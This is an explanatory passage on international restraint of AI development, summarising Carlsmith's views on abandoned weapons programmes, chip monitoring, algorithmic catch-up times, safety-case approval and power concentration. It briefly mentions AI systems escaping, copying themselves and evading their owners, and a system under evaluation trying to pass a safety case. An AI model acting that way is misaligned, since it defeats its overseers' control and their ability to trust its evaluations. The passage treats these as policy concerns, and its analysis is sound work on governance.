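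Carlsmith thinks people rely too much on the present political climate when they dismiss restraint. As AI changes more people's lives and dangerous incidents accumulate, governments may become willing to do much more. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. The war shows that governments can act on that scale, but the Allies were fighting enemies who had already invaded their neighbours, and a misaligned superintelligence might give no comparable warning.

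People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology might agree in advance on what would change their minds. Someone could promise to support an international slowdown if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, or if a system escaped, copied itself and evaded its owners. Current disagreement would then be less of an obstacle to preparing the mechanisms for a halt. But the agreed signs might appear too late, since an AI that can double the economy in seven years may already be hard to stop.

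### Technologies that states gave up

History contains many examples of people abandoning a powerful technology. People tend to forget them because a weapon cancelled before it is built leaves only a file and doesn't end up in museums or treaties.

States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and they abandoned most of them. These programmes resemble AI development in some relevant ways. The technology offered great military power, rivals distrusted each other, and a bomb needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for. But most of the countries that gave up were not leaders, and some could rely on an ally's weapons for protection, while the leading powers kept building. Nuclear weapons also earn no money during development, whereas each new AI model brings in customers. The record is therefore better evidence that lagging countries can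 be persuaded to stop than that the leaders will.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over an enemy, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. This shows that rivals can all stop without an enforceable agreement if each decides that the weapon isn't worth having. A government convinced that a superintelligence would probably destroy its own country might reach the same decision. But these states gave up little because they had nuclear weapons or were developing them, whereas no existing technology could replace what supporters of superintelligence hope to gain from it.

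The closest example in subject is a ten-year programme to develop machines that think, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in the 1980s. In the early 1990s DARPA cut the programme off and moved the money to practical uses of computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. That one funder's decision redirected a large part of the field. Today several rich companies in at least two countries pay for AI research, so no single funder could do the same. DARPA also seems to have acted because other work looked more useful, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would have done with a machine that was both useful and dangerous.

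These cases show that competition does not make every powerful technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence that states will give up AI. The technologies that states abandoned often had distant, uncertain benefits and were controlled by a single institution, and neither is true of AI.

States can break an agreement to stop. Carlsmith points out that the treaty banning biological weapons lacked effective means of verification, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme across many facilities for years after joining. A laboratory working on dangerous germs can look like one working on vaccines. An agreement on AI would have to cover two very different things, the chips and the methods that run on them.

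### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips. Only a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on equipment from a few suppliers, such as the Dutch firm ASML. Developers usually put the chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. An inspector could therefore count chips as they leave the factory, check that they reach their declared destination, and look for buildings with unusually large power supplies.

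Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for, since the same chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one. Anthropic therefore worries that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, even though the buildings are conspicuous. Engineers might make a data centre's use easier to verify by building checks into the hardware. Carlsmith mentions chips that report their location, chips that connect only to approved partners, and "attested" training, in which the hardware helps prove what kind of training took place. AI could speed up the development of these tools.

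A participant could still expel the inspectors and resume work. The other countries would then need a way to respond, such as cutting off supplies or, in an extreme case, attacking the data centres. Carlsmith suggests that parties to an agreement might deliberately build their data centres where others could destroy them. Each party could then trust the agreement more because no one could safely break it. This arrangement resembles nuclear deterrence and carries some of the same risk of war.

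Inspectors would have much less to find if they were looking for work on algorithms. An algorithmic improvement, such as a better network design or a more efficient training method, gets the same performance from less computing. A small team can work on one in an ordinary office and store it on a memory stick. The team's experiments do need computing power, which gives inspectors something to look for, but much less than a full training run.

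A determined government could still discourage research on better AI algorithms within its own country. It could make the research illegal, as many governments have done with research on chemical and biological weapons, and most scientists would not risk prison. Limiting the research is much harder between rival countries. The United States might become confident that China is building no new data centres, but it could hardly be sure that no Chinese institute was secretly improving algorithms.

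This uncertainty can restart the race even when both governments fear the technology, because each expects the other to continue in secret and so does the same. Removing the uncertainty completely would require watching researchers so closely that Carlsmith finds the surveillance itself frightening.

### How long before a secret project catches up

How long a halt can last depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

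Suppose the leading developers pause, and a secret project has a fraction *f* of the computing power that a leader used. To match the leader's model, the project must make its algorithms 1/*f* times as efficient. If the efficiency doubles every *h* months, it will be 2^(*t*/*h*) times as great after *t* months, so the project catches up when

2^(*t*/*h*) = 1/*f*, which gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*).

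With 10% of the computing power, the project needs a tenfold improvement, or about 3.3 doublings. At eight months per doubling, that takes 2.2 years. With 1%, it needs a hundredfold improvement, or about 6.6 doublings, which takes 4.4 years.

| Time for algorithms to become twice as efficient | Catch-up time with 10% of the computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AI doubles the pace) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
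| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 16 months (the pause halves the pace) | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |

The first and last rows illustrate two possibilities that Carlsmith raises. AI might automate much of the research and speed it up, but a pause might slow it down by reducing the number of people working on capabilities and the computing power they have for experiments. He expects a real slowdown if the pause greatly reduced both.

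Under the same formula, better chip monitoring that cuts a secret project from 10% of a leader's computing power to 1% adds 2.2 years to its catch-up time at the estimated pace of algorithmic research. Another tenfold cut, to 0.1%, adds only another 2.2 years. Halving the pace of algorithmic research doubles the catch-up time, however large the project is. Restricting algorithmic research would therefore matter most in a long pause, but it is also the hardest activity to police.

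The date of the halt also matters, because catching up with a paused leader is dangerous only if the leader's level is itself dangerous. Suppose the leaders stop when a dangerous system would still take ten times as much computing power as their best model. A project with 10% of their resources would then need a hundredfold improvement to build one, which takes 4.4 years instead of the 2.2 needed to match the leaders. Pausing later lets researchers learn from more advanced systems, but a halt just short of the danger leaves very little margin if someone cheats.

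A treaty could compensate for better algorithms by lowering its limit on computing power. If the limit started at 10,000 chips and fell by half every eight months, it would be 1,250 chips after two years, about 156 after four, and less than one after ten. Algorithms might well stop improving that fast long before then, but the calculation explains why Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades. He thinks a large coalition that monitored chips could be reasonably confident of holding dangerous AI back for a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer.

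Carlsmith thinks a delay of a few years would be useful, because he expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment research. That would probably not be long enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance human intelligence, since he expects most versions of it to take more than a decade. The weakness of long halts is therefore a bigger problem for the people who are most pessimistic about alignment than for those who want a few years of automated research.

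### Permission to continue

Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to accept a permanent halt than one with a procedure for approving each next step, though a permanent halt is easier to describe. He also thinks a permanent halt would probably break down before anyone had made superintelligence safe. Allowing approved steps would also keep approved projects further ahead of secret ones. If the approved projects' effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, doubled every two years, a secret project that began with 10% of it would need 3.3 years to catch up, instead of 2.2 if the approved projects stood still.

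Within a country, a neutral regulator can examine a company's safety case and keep its secrets, but rival powers have no such regulator. Suppose an American laboratory seeking approval for a new system has to show an international panel how it trained the system and why it believes the training worked. If some of the panel's members are Chinese, or secretly work for China, Washington will assume that Beijing will soon have the method. Beijing would have the same worry about its own laboratories' methods.

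A leak would give away a commercial advantage and also help a secret project catch up. If the method made training four times as efficient, that would equal two doublings, or 16 months of research. A secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would then need about 11 months to catch up instead of 27. The procedure for deciding when to continue could therefore shorten the time anyone can safely wait.

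Rivals could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods openly. They may lose little by doing so if spies are already stealing the methods. But the country in front would have to give up its lead in a technology that its armed forces may consider vital, and it would badly regret this if the agreement collapsed. Sharing only safety research is easier, though a good explanation of why a system is safe may reveal a lot about how it works.

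Alternatively, an AI system could read the safety case in a sealed environment, like the AI mediator for negotiations, and report only whether the case met the agreed standard. This would be harder than mediating, which only requires comparing two parties' positions. The AI would have to judge ambiguous evidence about a system that may be trying to pass, and both governments would have to trust the evaluator more than they trust each other's experts. Building that trust would take progress on alignment as well as diplomacy.

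Evaluators from countries outside the race might also help, although a rival could bribe them. Carlsmith considers green-lighting one of the main barriers to cooperation between adversaries. But he thinks a simple halt may still be worthwhile if the next step looks dangerous enough.

### Treaties, coalitions and sabotage

Proposals for an international halt differ mainly in who has to agree. Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to stop further AI progress, which the United States and China would join voluntarily and press other countries to follow. Because the treaty focuses on stopping, it avoids the hardest part of approving further development. But it requires the United States and China to trust each other first, and they have the most to lose from doing so.

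"Plan A", by the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, likewise relies on a deal between the two powers. It starts after a series of alarming events convinces the American government that AI is getting out of control. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, so its value doesn't depend on whether governments are likely to follow it. A detailed plan could help officials who suddenly want one. But it assumes that governments would make competent decisions while frightened and short of time, and the alarming events might not happen early enough.

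Other proposals rely less on consent. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, deny chips to adversaries and use AI to build a strong military lead. It would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted its rules. Carlsmith observes that such a coalition could also enforce safety limits. But the democracies would first have to win the race, and everyone would face the risks of racing until they did.

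Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage will restrain dangerous projects. If each country can disrupt its rivals' data centres, none can safely rush to build superintelligence. This deterrent needs no treaty and could emerge from motives governments already have. Carlsmith thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it stops working once somebody develops an effective defence against sabotage.

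An agreement to slow down therefore need not be purely voluntary. A government might join partly out of fear of the technology, partly for a share of the benefits, and partly because other countries would cut off its chip supply if it refused. This mix of motives makes some kind of restraint more likely than goodwill alone would, but also more dangerous, because pressuring a reluctant country to comply can start a war.

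### Who would hold the power

A national AI regulator could certify the most powerful systems without controlling them, just as an aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Keeping regulation separate from control is harder between rival powers, because no neutral body exists to do the certifying. The simplest solutions are to merge the leading projects into one or to let one country enforce the rules with overwhelming force, but either would put extraordinary power in a few hands.

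Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could lead to abuses of power. If a single project learned to align superintelligence, the people in charge could use the system to dominate everyone else, and no competitor could stop them. Less dramatic abuses are possible too. Officials who decide how fast AI may develop could favour friendly companies, and an agency with the right to search for illegal data centres could use that right against political opponents.

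Racing also concentrates power, since the winner might be a single company or government. A slower transition would give legislatures and courts more time to adapt. Carlsmith suggests designing any international regime with several independent bodies, transparency rules, and clauses that end its powers on a fixed date unless governments renew them. But a regime that expires easily is also easier to wait out.

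Restraint can also shift power between countries. If democracies regulate their companies and an authoritarian rival does not, the democracies may lose a lead they would want to keep. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A joint freeze would in principle preserve countries' relative positions, but in practice it might give those that are behind time to catch up. How much this matters depends on how likely it is that anyone can control a superintelligence, because a lead in building one is worth nothing if nobody can.

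Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what happens if governments that are behind fear that powerful AI would let the United States overrule them on everything or even destroy them as states. Such a government might attack before the technology was ready, or develop AI more recklessly to keep up. The United States could try to reassure it by promising never to use AI in this way. The promise would not commit the United States to slowing down, but rivals would have less reason to race if they believed it.

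Such a promise is hard to believe. A government normally keeps its word partly because breaking it would damage its reputation. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 units from dominating a rival and lose 20 from the damage to its reputation. It would make the promise and break it once it had the AI, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. The promise would distinguish an honest government from an aggressive one only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 100. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because penalties that are large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly stronger. A second problem is that even sincere leaders will leave office, and nobody knows how their successors will behave with so much power.

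The outlook improves when the rival is uncertain. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give a country such dominance, a 40% chance that the United States would then be the first to gain it, and a 30% chance that the United States would use it to destroy other states. The overall risk is 6%. A modest reassurance that lowered the last figure to 15% would halve the risk to 3%, which might be enough to prevent an attack even though the promise was far from certain.

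One measure Patell and Guest discuss is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. A model would then refuse a general's order to disable another country's government. But this would reassure a rival government only if that government believed that the model followed its specification and that nobody could retrain it in secret. Making a model follow its specification is technical alignment. If researchers could do this reliably and prove it to a suspicious foreign government, they would also make it easier for rivals to agree to slow down.
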